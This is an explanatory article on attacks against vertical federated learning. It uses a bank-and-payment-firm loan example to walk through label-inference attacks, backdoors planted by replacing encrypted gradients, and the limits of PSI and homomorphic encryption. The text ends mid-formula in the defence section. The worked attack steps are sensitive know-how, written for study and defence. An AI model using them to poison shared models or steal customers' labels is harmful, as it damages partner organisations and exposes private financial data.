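# Protecting the model in vertical federated learning when one party is malicious

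## How vertical federated learning works

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets organisations that hold different information about the same people train a machine-learning model together without giving each other their records. For example, a bank knows its customers' incomes and repayment histories, while a financial-technology firm in the same region may have shopping and bill-payment records for many of those customers. With VFL, they can use both sets of information to train a model that predicts who will repay a loan, while each keeps its data on its own machines. Each organisation holds one piece of the finished model, and every prediction requires all the pieces. The bank therefore depends on the firm for as long as it uses the model, and a dishonest firm can influence every lending decision made with it.

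*SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) defined the two organisations' roles in terms that are still used. The *active party* holds the labels, which are the known outcomes the model learns to predict, and usually some features as well. A *passive party* holds only features. Here the bank is active, because it knows which past customers repaid, and the firm is passive. The example follows *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), except that *ADI* gives the labels to the firm, which doesn't change how the system works. A system can have several passive parties, but *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes two-party systems as the most common case, and *ADI* puts the usual maximum at four participants.

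### From shared customers to a joint prediction

According to *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a VFL project starts with the active party defining the task, collecting labels and recruiting the passive parties. All the parties then agree on the incentives and the design of the models, and commit to taking part in both training and prediction. The active party does not have to tell the others what the model is for.

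Next the parties line up their records. Row 1 at the bank must describe the same customer as row 1 at the firm, yet neither wants to show the other its full customer list. They use private set intersection (PSI), a protocol that lets them find the records they have in common without revealing the rest. If the bank has 100,000 customers and the firm 80,000, and 30,000 people appear on both lists, the standard method trains only on those 30,000.

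Training runs in rounds. At the start of each round the bank picks a small batch of customers and sends their identifiers to the firm. Each party looks up its own features for these customers and feeds them to its *bottom model*, the part of the joint model that it alone runs. For one customer, with x₁ standing for the bank's features and x₂ for the firm's, the bottom models compute

z₁ = f₁(x₁; θ₁) and z₂ = f₂(x₂; θ₂)

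where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters that training adjusts. Each output is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that condenses the features into a form no person can read. The firm sends z₂ to the *top model*, F, which has parameters ψ of its own and combines the embeddings into a prediction:

ŷ = F(z₁, z₂; ψ)

That completes the forward pass. In the backward pass the bank compares the prediction ŷ with the true label y and computes the loss ℓ, a number that grows with the error. It adjusts ψ so as to lower the loss. It then works out ∂ℓ/∂z₂, the gradient of the loss with respect to the firm's embedding, and sends this to the firm. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, and each entry gives the direction and strength of the change that would have affected the loss most. The firm knows neither the label nor the top model, but the chain rule of calculus lets it finish the calculation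 for its own parameters:

∂ℓ/∂θ₂ = Σ (∂ℓ/∂z₂) · (∂z₂/∂θ₂)

with the sum running over the customers in the batch. It moves θ₂ a small step against this gradient, the bank does the same with θ₁, and a new round begins. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, set this out as the general training procedure for neural networks, to be repeated until the model stops improving. The parties can encrypt the embeddings and gradients they exchange, at a cost in computing time.

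To make a joint prediction, the parties run the forward pass but not the backward pass. When someone applies for a loan, the bank sends the applicant's identifier to the firm, the firm returns an embedding, and the top model produces the *posterior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes. The bank never sees the features the firm used to compute the embedding.

### Three designs

In the simplest design the top model is a fixed rule with nothing to learn, typically a sum. Logistic regression across two parties works this way. Each party multiplies its features by its weights and adds up the results, so that its whole embedding is a single number. The top model adds the two numbers and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

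p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ + z₂))

For an applicant with a low income and a missed payment, the bank's bottom model might output −1.2. The firm's data on the applicant look better, so its bottom model outputs +0.5. The sum is −0.7, which the sigmoid converts to a repayment probability of about 0.33. The bank's output alone would have given 0.23.

To illustrate a training step with the same figures, suppose this was a past customer who repaid, so y = 1. With the usual loss for logistic regression, the gradient with respect to the total is p − y, here −0.67, and both parties use it to update their weights. If the firm's +0.5 came from a single feature with the value 2 and the weight 0.25, and the step size is 0.1, the firm raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.67 × 2, to about 0.38. It would now contribute +0.77 for the same customer. The gradient's negative sign also reveals that the customer repaid, which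 is one reason for encrypting gradients.

Under the fixed rule, each party could also use a neural network instead of these simple bottom models, and the outputs would still be summed. Liu and colleagues call all designs with a fixed rule aggVFL, and call the second design, in which the top model is itself trainable, splitVFL. In splitVFL, the top model is usually a neural network and receives the embeddings joined into one long list. It can learn combinations that a sum cannot express, for example that heavy spending in the firm's data matters only when the bank's data show a low income. It also learns how much weight to give each party. Recent research on attacks has concentrated on neural networks, for which splitVFL is the standard design.

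The third design uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree sends each record left or right at a series of questions ("is the monthly bill below 5,000?") until it reaches a leaf, which carries a number. Boosting builds many trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. In VFL, choosing good questions is difficult because the bank holds the labels and the firm holds some of the features.

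Cheng and colleagues solved it as follows. For every customer the bank computes g and h, the first and second derivatives of the loss at the current prediction. For a yes-or-no label these are p − y and p(1 − p), so g would reveal the label. The bank therefore encrypts both with homomorphic encryption (HE), which permits calculation on data that stay encrypted, and sends them to the firm. The firm sorts the customers into buckets by each of its features, adds up the encrypted values in every bucket without being able to read them, and returns the totals. After decrypting these, the bank scores each possible split:

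gain = ½ [ Gₗ²/(Hₗ + λ) + Gᵣ²/(Hᵣ + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ

G and H are the sums of g and h over all customers at that point in the tree, and the subscripts mark the groups that would go left and right. The constant λ discourages extreme leaf values, and γ discourages needless splits. If the best split uses one of the firm's features, the firm records the feature and threshold in a private lookup table and tells the bank only the entry's number and which customers go left. Each finished leaf receives the value −G/(H + λ). The procedure needs no third party, and Cheng and colleagues proved that, from the same starting settings, it yields the same model that XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, would build from the pooled data.

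In the paper's example of a prediction with three parties, the active party holds the first question. It finds that the customer's bill of 4,367 is below the threshold of 5,000 and takes the left branch. The next question belongs to party 3, so the active party asks it to look up the entry and answer. This continues until the customer reaches a leaf.

Other tree systems, surveyed in *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025), collect the answers all at once. Each party marks a leaf 1 if its own questions leave that leaf open and 0 if they rule it out. If one party submits 0, 0, 1, 1 and another submits 1, 1, 1, 0, only the third leaf has a 1 from both, so that leaf supplies the value. The survey also covers systems in which information flows the other way during training. The passive parties send the rank order of their customers on each feature,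 blurred with random noise, and the active party finds the splits by itself. On a public credit dataset of 150,000 people, Qian and colleagues found both kinds of XGBoost about equally accurate, but the ranking kind needed about 36 exchanges between the parties and the other kind about 120.

Liu and colleagues class trees with the fixed-rule systems because the function that picks the best split is not itself trained. For security, the difference between trees and summed models seems more important than this similarity, because a passive party can add a large number to a summed model but can only choose left or right in a tree.

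### Who holds the top model

The active party usually runs the top model, and may do so without contributing any features. Some systems add a separate *coordinator*. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2023) note in *Vertical Federated Learning* that in practice either the active party or a trusted third party takes this role. Coordinators do quite different jobs. In the neural-network system of Pang and colleagues, the coordinator runs the top model and returns the result to both participants, so even the party with the labels has to send it an embedding. The coordinators that Qian and colleagues describe mostly distribute encryption keys and take little part in training. Anyone assessing a system has to find out what its coordinator does, because that determines who receives the embeddings and who sees the predictions.

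### The contrast with horizontal federated learning

Google proposed federated learning in 2016 for a different situation, in which millions of phones each hold the same kind of data about a different user. This is *horizontal* federated learning. Two banks in different cities could use it, since they record the same features of different customers. Each bank trains a complete model on its own customers' data and sends the updated parameters to a server, which merges them and sends the result back. After training, each bank has a full model and makes predictions on its own. A malicious participant can corrupt that model during training, but Pang and colleagues point out that it cannot influence the inputs to another participant's predictions afterwards.

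In VFL, every party contributes to every prediction. This is slightly less true of tree models, because in the design of Cheng and colleagues a party contributes only when the path through a tree reaches one of its questions. With many trees, most parties still contribute to the predictions for most customers. The bank also cannot easily drop a partner it has come to distrust, because removing one party typically means rebuilding the whole system, according to Zhao and colleagues.

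### Where VFL is in use

Most of the known uses are in Chinese finance and advertising. WeBank, an online bank, works with an invoice agency to build risk models of its business customers. Qian and colleagues also report that ByteDance trains joint tree models to improve its advertising, that Tencent connects advertisers with advertising platforms in the same way, and that Ant Group applies the technique to credit risk and hospital data. Several open-source packages offer tree models. FATE and ByteDance's Fedlearner include the method of Cheng and colleagues, while Ant Group's SecretFlow, Alibaba's FederatedScope and the specialised FedTree have their own.

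It is uncertain how widely VFL has been adopted. Liu and colleagues described significant growth in commercial projects, but Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at WeBank, say that very few VFL systems have reached real applications, partly because real data seldom fit the method. They sampled databases from WikiDBs, a public collection built from Wikidata, treated each database as a party, and examined pairs that shared columns or were linked through other databases. Only 0.2 per cent of these pairs had records that matched in full. In about two-thirds of the pairs, one party had fewer than half as many columns as the other.

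The first figure probably isn't a good guide to banks. The tables in WikiDBs average 118 rows and cover all sorts of subjects, while a bank and a payment firm can often match customers by telephone number. The imbalance is more likely to apply to banks, since the real VFL datasets in an earlier benchmark were very uneven in how much each party's features matter.

### Dishonest parties and how to score an attack

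Security research distinguishes between two kinds of dishonest party. A *semi-honest* (or honest-but-curious) party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. For example, a firm might store every gradient to guess which customers repaid. A *malicious* party may depart from the protocol or supply false data, for instance by sending an embedding that its bottom model never produced. A method that protects against semi-honest parties may not protect against malicious ones.

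Two measurements describe an attack on the predictions. *Main-task accuracy* is accuracy on records that nobody has tampered with. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked records that receive the attacker's chosen prediction. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who wants both to be high, because the active party has no reason to look closer at a model that still works normally on untampered records.

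An attack success rate also needs a baseline. If the firm tampers with 200 loan applications and the model approves 150 of them, the rate is 75 per cent. But if the model would have approved 120 of them anyway, the rate would have been 60 per cent without any tampering, and the tampering may have changed the outcome for as few as 30 people.

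## Setting out what a malicious party can see and change

A threat model states who the attacker is, what it wants, what it can do and what it knows. Anyone assessing a VFL system should write one before reading the research on attacks, because a success rate of 90 per cent means little to a bank whose partners cannot get the information the attack requires. The attacker here is a single passive party, such as the firm in the loan example. An active party could cheat too, but it already holds the labels and can simply change them, as Liu, Yi and Chen (2020) observe in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*.

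### What the attacker may want

The firm may want the model to make a particular decision about particular people. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, suggest an attacker who sells a service that changes the outcome of bank loan applications. This attacker only needs to succeed with the applicants who pay.

The same firm can also use a *backdoor*. During training, it makes the model associate a signal, called the trigger, with the prediction "will repay". After training, it adds the trigger to the embedding of any applicant it wants approved.

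An attacker who wants to damage the bank may prefer to make the model less accurate overall. *VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a software library for testing VFL attacks and defences, includes two such attacks, in which the passive party supplies noisy data or leaves features out. The bank could easily mistake either for a technical fault.

The last aim is to get money from the bank itself. Passive parties usually ask for payment, according to *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Some schemes set each party's profit by the measured value of its data. Under such a scheme, a firm could earn more by making the model rely on its embeddings more than its data justify.

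A malicious party may also steal labels for their own value. Fu and colleagues mention using them to build a rival business or selling them to criminals. More often, the attacker steals labels to plant a backdoor, since it usually has to know which training records belong to the class it wants the model to predict.

### What it controls and what it lacks

The firm controls its own records, its bottom model and that model's training settings. It can send any numbers as an embedding, in training or at prediction time. When updating its parameters, it can ignore, enlarge or replace the gradients it receives. It may also use features that the parties never agreed on. When Fu and colleagues let the attacker in a ten-participant system add two features that other parties also held, the attacker's F1 score for inferring labels rose from 0.64 to 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed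 cases and false alarms.

The firm has no access to the labels, the top model's parameters and design, or other parties' features, embeddings and gradients. It also cannot change how the bank combines the embeddings.

An attacker in horizontal federated learning has advantages that one in VFL lacks, including labels for its own records. But the server dilutes the attacker's updates by averaging them with those of other participants, while nothing dilutes the embeddings that the firm sends in VFL. Liu, Yi and Chen give this as one reason the two settings need different attacks.

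### What it may know

Most published attacks assume the attacker has the same powers but differ in what the attacker must know. Qiu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge: the posteriors, a few labels of the target class, and a few labels of every class.

An attacker that sees the *posteriors* can measure how close it is to the prediction it wants. It can use them to find its most influential embeddings or to improve an embedding step by step. Qiu and colleagues argue that a deployment may reveal posteriors when the passive party uses the predictions for its own decisions, or when the parties need them to value each other's data. A coordinator may also reveal them, as in Pang and colleagues' system. In ordinary lending, though, the bank has no need to tell the firm an applicant's score.

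*A few labels of the target class* are easier to get. Some attacks need only one, including the gradient-replacement backdoor of Liu, Yi and Chen and the attack that He and Chang (2025) propose in *HASSLE*. *HASSLE* lists phishing, stolen passwords and collusion with a customer of both organisations as ways to get such a label. Collusion is very easy for a loan model because borrowers know whether they repaid, so an employee of the firm who once had a loan from the bank could provide the label.

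*A few labels of every class* take more effort to obtain, especially when some classes are rare or embarrassing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy labels from its own employees. Their experiments used only four labels per class for photographs, but 35 per class for medical images. Qiu and colleagues describe a financial company that poses as an adviser and asks customers about their loans elsewhere. They give 1 per cent of the records as an example of a small portion, which would be 300 of the 30,000 customers in the bank's training set. Collecting diagnoses from 300 patients would be much harder.

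All this assumes that the attacker knows what the labels mean. In *LEA*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) expect a passive party to know the type of task and the number of classes because it takes part in the training, while Zhao and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely have such knowledge. The contract will often determine whether a passive party knows this, but a firm that has been told nothing could probably still guess why a lender wants its bill-payment records.

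An attacker that has neither posteriors nor labels cannot carry out the attacks of Qiu and colleagues. It can still make the model less accurate, because the noisy-data and missing-feature attacks in Zou and colleagues' library require no knowledge of the task.

For the loan system, a threat model might read as follows:

- The attacker is the payment firm, acting alone. The bank is honest.
- It wants approval for applicants who pay it, and a larger fee from the bank.
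- It may send any embedding in training and at prediction time, and may update its bottom model in any way.
- It sees the identifiers of the customers in each batch and an unencrypted gradient for each of them. It does not see posteriors.
- It knows that the model predicts repayment, and can learn the outcome for up to 50 past borrowers of each class.

The bank can check each line against the contract or the software. The limit of 50 is a judgement, and a cautious bank would repeat its tests with a higher limit. If the bank later encrypts the gradients, the fourth line changes, and the bank has to reconsider every attack that relies on reading them.

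### Reading labels from gradients

*Label inference* means working out the active party's private labels from gradients, embeddings or predictions. It is easiest when the top model is a fixed sum. Suppose the bank sorts borrowers into three classes: repaid on time, repaid late and defaulted. Each party's embedding then has three numbers, one score per class, and the top model adds them to give totals u₁, u₂ and u₃. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

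pⱼ = e^(uⱼ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃))

The usual loss for a customer whose true class is y is ℓ = −log p_y, which equals −u_y + log(e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃)). Differentiating with respect to each total gives

∂ℓ/∂uⱼ = pⱼ − 1 if j is the true class, and pⱼ if it is not.

Since the totals are plain sums, the gradient for the firm's embedding is the same as the gradient for the totals. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is negative and the others are positive.

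Say the model predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for a customer who in fact repaid on time, which is class 1. The firm receives

(0.2 − 1, 0.7, 0.1) = (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1)

and the only negative entry is the first. The model favoured class 2, but its mistake does not protect the customer, because the bank computes the gradient from the true label. The firm can also add 1 to the negative entry and recover the full posterior, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). A fixed top model therefore gives away posteriors for the training records even if the bank never shares a prediction.

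Fu and colleagues call this *direct label inference* and report 100 per cent accuracy on all six datasets they tested. It works only on training records, because the attacker receives no gradients at prediction time, and it needs a separate gradient for each record. If the gradients are averaged over a batch, their signs no longer correspond to individual customers, although *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) reports recovering labels even from encrypted, batch-averaged gradients.

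A trainable top model removes this direct reading. In the simplest case it has a single layer, which multiplies the embeddings by a table of weights W to get the class totals. The firm's gradient is then

∂ℓ/∂z₂ = W₂ᵀ(p − y)

where W₂ is the part of the table that applies to the firm's embedding, ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The entries of the gradient no longer correspond to classes, and there may not even be the same number of them.

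Suppose the firm sends two numbers, and the top model weights them by (1, −1) for class 1, (0.5, 2) for class 2 and (−1, 1) for class 3. With the same prediction as before, the gradient is (−0.55, 2.3) if the true label is class 1, and (1.45, 0.3), which has no negative entry, if it is class 3. Without W₂, the firm cannot identify the true class from the signs.

### What the direction of a gradient still gives away

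The label still affects the gradient. With two classes, the two entries of p − y always add up to zero, so every gradient is a multiple of the difference between the two classes' weights. Gradients for customers in different classes point in opposite directions, so an attacker who knows one customer's label can infer all the others.

The pattern is weaker with more classes. He and Chang show that early in training, when the model gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, the true class's weights are multiplied by 1/C − 1 in the gradient and every other class's weights by 1/C. For ten classes these factors are −0.9 and 0.1, so the true class largely determines the gradient's direction. Extra layers in the top model obscure this pattern at first, because their random starting weights mix the signals and their activation functions block some of them. But as training continues, records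 of the same class start to activate the same parts of the network, and their gradients become similar again.

He and Chang's attack, built on this analysis, skips the first pass through the data. In later passes, the attacker measures how closely the direction of each record's gradient matches that of one known record, averages the results and selects the best matches. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at least 99 per cent of the selected records belonged to the target class, whether the top model had one layer or five. On census data with two income classes, the figure was 100 per cent with one layer and with four. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 100 per cent with up to three layers, but 84 per cent with four and 42 per cent with five.

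These percentages cover only the records the attacker was most confident about. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the attacker picked about 1,250. That is plenty to plant a backdoor, but an attacker trying to steal all the labels would do worse.

### Completing the model

Fu and colleagues found another way to get around a trainable top model, using the bottom model instead of the gradients. Training with the bank's gradients makes the firm's bottom model produce embeddings that help predict the label. The firm keeps this bottom model, so it needs only a substitute for the top model to predict the label.

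In the *passive* attack, the firm follows the protocol throughout. After training, it adds a few new layers to its bottom model and trains the completed model on a small number of labelled records. It also uses a semi-supervised method to learn from its unlabelled records, partly by treating the model's own predictions as labels. The completed model can then predict a label for anyone whose features the firm holds, including people who were not in the training data.

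In the *active* attack the firm also changes its *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. For each parameter it keeps a running average v of recent gradients and compares it with the value used in the previous round, v_last:

r = 1 + γ · v / v_last

The firm keeps r between a minimum and a maximum and moves the parameter in proportion to r · v_last. Fu and colleagues set γ to 1. If v_last was 0.10 and v is now 0.08, r is 1.8 and the firm acts as if the average were 0.18. If v is now −0.05 instead, r drops to 0.5 and the step shrinks. The firm thus takes larger steps while a parameter keeps moving in one direction and smaller steps when it starts to oscillate.

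With this optimiser, the firm's bottom model learns faster than the bank's. The firm's embeddings become useful sooner, the top model learns to rely on them, and the returned gradients train the firm's model further. Fu and colleagues checked this with a tool that highlights the parts of an image on which a prediction depends. In their sample images, the joint model's predictions depended more on the attacker's half after the active attack. The attack is difficult to detect because the firm's bottom model really produced every embedding the bank receives.

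The experiments used neural networks and mostly two parties, each with half of every image, text or list of features. The table gives the percentage of labels inferred correctly. For CIFAR-100, a label counts as correct if the true class is among the top five guesses. For the breast-tissue images, the table instead gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Labels known to attacker | Training records, passive | Training records, active | New records, passive | New records, active |
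|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 40 | 80.2 | 84.8 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 400 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 43.2 | 47.0 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 40 | 72.1 | 78.2 | 54.4 | 60.0 |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 100 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Breast-tissue images | 70 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |

The attacker gained from the joint training. With 40 labels for CIFAR-10, it identified 80 per cent of the training labels using the trained bottom model, but only 17 per cent using an untrained one. With the trained model and just ten labels, one for each class, it identified 66 per cent.

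Criteo is the closest to the business data that VFL systems use, but its result is harder to judge. It has two classes, so random guessing would score 50 per cent, and the joint model itself reached only 71. The attacker's 68 per cent is therefore a poor result for stealing labels, but it is close to the accuracy of the joint model.

The altered optimiser improved the attack by half a percentage point on Criteo when the attacker held half the features, but helped much more when the attacker held few. With 12.5 per cent of the features, the passive attack hardly worked, while the active attack reached about 60 per cent. The active attack had little effect on the joint model's performance. Accuracy fell from 82.8 to 81.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by less than 0.1 points on Criteo, and the score on the breast-tissue images rose slightly. Adding parties weakened the attack, but on the tissue images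 the active version still scored above 0.70 with eight participants and about 0.60 with ten.

### What later work found

He and Chang re-tested several label inference methods on top models of different depths, again counting only the most confident selections. On CIFAR-10, at least 98 per cent of the selections made by the passive method of Fu and colleagues were correct at every depth. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, all of its selections were correct with up to four layers, but only 51 per cent were with five. In a backdoor attack called VILLAIN, the attacker infers labels by replacing some embeddings with one from a known record of the target class and watching how the size of the gradient changes. Only 9 to 16 per cent of this method's selections were correct on CIFAR-10, where random choice would give 10. He and Chang found that with a non-linear top model,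 the swaps did not reliably change the predictions in the way the method assumes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, ask why attacks like that of Fu and colleagues work. They estimated the *mutual information* between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Across five image datasets, the highest value in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest in the bottom models, and the gap grew as they added parties. They conclude that bottom models mostly learn to describe features, and that most of the mapping from features to labels happens in the top model.

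They then changed the tasks so that the labels no longer matched the natural groupings in the data. On three such tasks, the attacks became much less accurate or failed completely. In the original tests, photographs of ships look alike and share the label "ship", so an attacker who can group similar pictures needs little else to infer the labels. A loan model may be less exposed, because customers who repay and customers who default may not form two distinct groups in the firm's data. This may also partly explain the modest results on Criteo.

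The paper includes a proof that mutual information with the labels rises from layer to layer, but the experiments are better evidence. Each layer of a bottom model only transforms what it receives, and by the data processing inequality, a transformation cannot add information about the true labels. Later layers can make that information easier to use, which matters a great deal to an attacker with 40 labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues also report that moving three layers from the bottom models to the top one reduced attack accuracy to the level of guessing. They concentrated on attacks that work from embeddings, so this result doesn't establish protection against He and Chang's gradient-direction attack.

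Jiang and colleagues also use natural groupings, in an attack that needs no labels. The attacker sorts its records into as many clusters as there are classes and tries every way of assigning the labels to the clusters. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model for one round and compares the resulting gradients with those from the real training. The closest match shows which label belongs to which cluster. There are only two possible assignments for two classes but 3,628,800 for ten, so Jiang and colleagues split larger tasks into two-class problems, which reduces the work to the order of n³ for n classes. They report accuracy 50 to 90 per cent better than that of earlier attacks without labelled data.

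The method depends on two conditions that a real system may not meet. First, the attacker's own features must separate the classes. Jiang and colleagues support this with clustering results, such as 79 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but those results come from image-clustering research outside VFL. Second, if the top model is trainable, its starting weights must have the same sign as those in the attacker's simulated copy. In the paper, all these weights are positive, but neural networks normally start with a random mix of positive and negative weights.

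## Checking what the cryptography protects

Several of these attacks work only if the firm can read the gradients, so the bank may decide to encrypt them. Before relying on encryption, it should distinguish three properties. *Secrecy of inputs* means nobody learns more about another party's data than the agreed output reveals. *Correct execution* means every party carries out the agreed calculation. *Truth of inputs* means the numbers a party enters describe its real customers. A system that keeps every input secret can still produce a wrong result, even if it calculates correctly, because a party may have invented its data.

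### Private set intersection

One common kind of PSI uses secret exponents. Both parties hash each customer identifier to a number h with the same public function. The bank raises its numbers to a secret power a, the firm raises its numbers to a secret power b, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. They exchange the results, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power, again keeping only the remainder. Since (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, a customer on both lists ends up as the same number on both.

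In a small example, the prime is 23, the bank's power is 2, the firm's power is 3, and a shared customer has the hash 3. The bank sends 3² = 9, and the firm cubes this to get 729, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The firm's own calculation gives 3³ = 27, so it sends the remainder, 4, which the bank squares to get the same 16. A customer with the hash 2 would produce 18. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither party can identify the people behind the numbers that don't match.

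PSI still reveals the matches, so the firm learns which of its customers have an account at the bank, and the bank learns which of its customers use the firm. In their survey of VFL, Liu and colleagues describe two attempts to hide the matches. The first adds decoy identifiers to protect a party with far fewer customers than its partner. The second trains on everyone who appears on either list and generates synthetic data for the missing records, but it works only for unbalanced two-class tasks and takes extra computation.

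PSI does not stop the firm from listing people who are not its customers or leaving out real ones. Suppose the firm buys a marketing list of 10,000 telephone numbers and adds them to its own. If 2,500 of the added numbers match, the firm learns that 2,500 strangers have accounts at the bank, and these people enter the training set with whatever features the firm invents.

*A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) cites several PSI protocols that are secure against malicious parties. These protocols prevent cheating during the matching, but they still match whatever list a party enters. So the bank also needs ordinary checks, such as comparing the length of the firm's list with the firm's audited customer numbers.

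### Homomorphic encryption

HE protects the numbers that the parties exchange during training. The widely used Paillier scheme encrypts a number m as

c = (1 + n)ᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

where n is the product of two secret primes, r is a fresh random number, and "mod n²" means the remainder after dividing by n². Everyone may know n, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies its number by k. With a toy n of 15, the number 2 can encrypt to 158 and 3 to 28. Their product leaves 149 after division by 225, and 149 decrypts to 5. Whoever did the multiplication saw none of the three numbers.

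What HE hides, and from whom, depends on who holds the key. In Cheng and colleagues' tree system, the bank holds the key, so the firm cannot read the derivatives that would reveal the labels. Other systems give the key to a third party, so neither the bank nor the firm can read what the other sends.

HE doesn't constrain what a party submits. The firm can encrypt any embedding it likes, and it can change encrypted numbers without being able to read them. For example, it can add an encrypted −1 to an encrypted 0.7 to get an encrypted −0.3. The bank, which holds the key, can misuse the scheme too. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes an attack on the tree system in which the bank hides extra numbers in the last digits of the encrypted derivatives. The totals the firm sends back then reveal part of the order of its customers on each feature.

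### Recovering labels from averaged gradients

*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies a system in which a trusted third party holds the key and the top model is a fixed sum followed by softmax. The parties exchange encrypted embeddings and gradients. The firm combines the encrypted gradients into one batch-averaged gradient for its own parameters and adds a random mask. The third party decrypts the result without learning the gradient, and the firm removes the mask. The firm therefore sees only one averaged gradient per batch, not the gradient for any single customer. According to the paper, people commonly assumed that such averages were safe to share, and projects such as FATE worked this way.

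The averages reveal more than they seem to, because the firm knows how its own data for each customer entered them. Take a batch of two customers, A and B. For A, the last layer of the firm's bottom model receives the numbers (1, 2), and for B it receives (3, 1). Write a and b for the gradients of the loss with respect to A's and B's totals for class 1. These are the values that encryption is supposed to hide. After undoing the averaging, the firm has a gradient of (0.1, −1.3) for the layer's two class 1 weights, so it knows that

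a + 3b = 0.1
2a + b = −1.3

The only solution is a = −0.8 and b = 0.3. As in direct label inference, a negative value marks the true class, so A belongs to class 1 and B does not.

In general, for each class, the firm has one equation per number entering the last layer and one unknown per customer. Liu, Zou and colleagues prove that the firm can recover every label when the batch is no larger than the rank of the matrix of these layer inputs, which is the largest number of customers whose inputs are linearly independent. Their smaller networks feed 32 numbers into the last layer, so this result can cover batches of up to 32 customers.

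For larger batches, the attacker searches for the labels. It starts with random guesses for every label and for the bank's embeddings, calculates the gradient they would produce, and measures its squared distance from the real gradient. It then adjusts the guesses to reduce the distance and repeats. It only needs to find which entry is negative for each customer, not the exact values. Unlike the model completion attacks of Fu and colleagues, the search requires no labelled records. The table gives the percentage of labels recovered.

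| Records per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| 512 | 93.4 | 96.9 |
| 2,048 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, model completion with four labels per class recovered 69.8 per cent in its passive form and 74.1 per cent in its active form.

The fixed top model helped the attacker, who could simulate it exactly. If the top model is trainable, the attacker also has to guess its parameters, which makes the search harder but not impossible. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists a later version of the attack that works on trainable top models if the attacker knows how common each class is. For a loan model, that is roughly the default rate, which a payment firm could probably estimate.

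### Replacing gradients that nobody can read

Liu, Zou and colleagues also planted a backdoor despite the encryption. If the attacker has already inferred a customer's label, it can change the label's effect with two additions. Suppose the encrypted gradient is (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1), so the true class is 1, and the attacker wants class 2. It adds an encrypted 1 to the first entry and an encrypted −1 to the second. The gradient becomes (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), which is what the bank would have sent if the customer belonged to class 2.

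The other method skips label inference and needs only one record that the attacker knows to belong to the target class. Suppose the firm wants the trigger to mean "will repay". Customer 17 carries the trigger and defaulted. Customer 42 is the firm's employee, who repaid a loan from the bank. The firm receives one row of ciphertexts for each:

| Customer | What the firm holds | Hidden gradient (repaid, defaulted) |
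|---|---|---|
| 17, with trigger | 8f2c…, 41b7… | (0.6, −0.6) |
| 42, known to have repaid | d05e…, 7a19… | (−0.3, 0.3) |

The firm copies the second row over the first without decrypting either. Both rows now contain encryptions of (−0.3, 0.3), so the firm updates its bottom model as if customer 17 had repaid. It can also multiply the copied values by ten while they are still encrypted, which increases their effect on the update. The third party sees only a masked sum over the batch, so it cannot detect the replacement.

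The attacker also tampers with the forward pass. It pairs each triggered record with a known record of the target class and sends the known record's embedding in place of the triggered record's. It may instead send random numbers for the triggered records, which keeps the bank's side of the model from learning their true labels.

In the experiments, the attacker knew ten records of the target class and put the trigger on about 1 per cent of the training records. The trigger was four altered pixels in photographs and a particular value of one text feature in NUS-WIDE, a dataset of pictures with text tags. Liu, Zou and colleagues report attack success rates above 90 per cent in some settings, with main-task accuracy still high. Multiplying the gradients by too large a factor ruined the main task, so they settled on ten. The CIFAR tests used only 20 triggered images, so each image accounted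 for five percentage points of the success rate. That sample is large enough to show that encryption doesn't block the attack, but too small to measure the success rate precisely.

### Disguising the labels

The paper's own defence, a *confusional autoencoder*, changes the labels before training. The bank trains a small network, the encoder, to turn each true label y into a fake label ỹ, and another, the decoder, to turn it back into ŷ. It minimises

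L = CE(y, ŷ) − λ₁ · CE(y, ỹ) − λ₂ · Entropy(ỹ)

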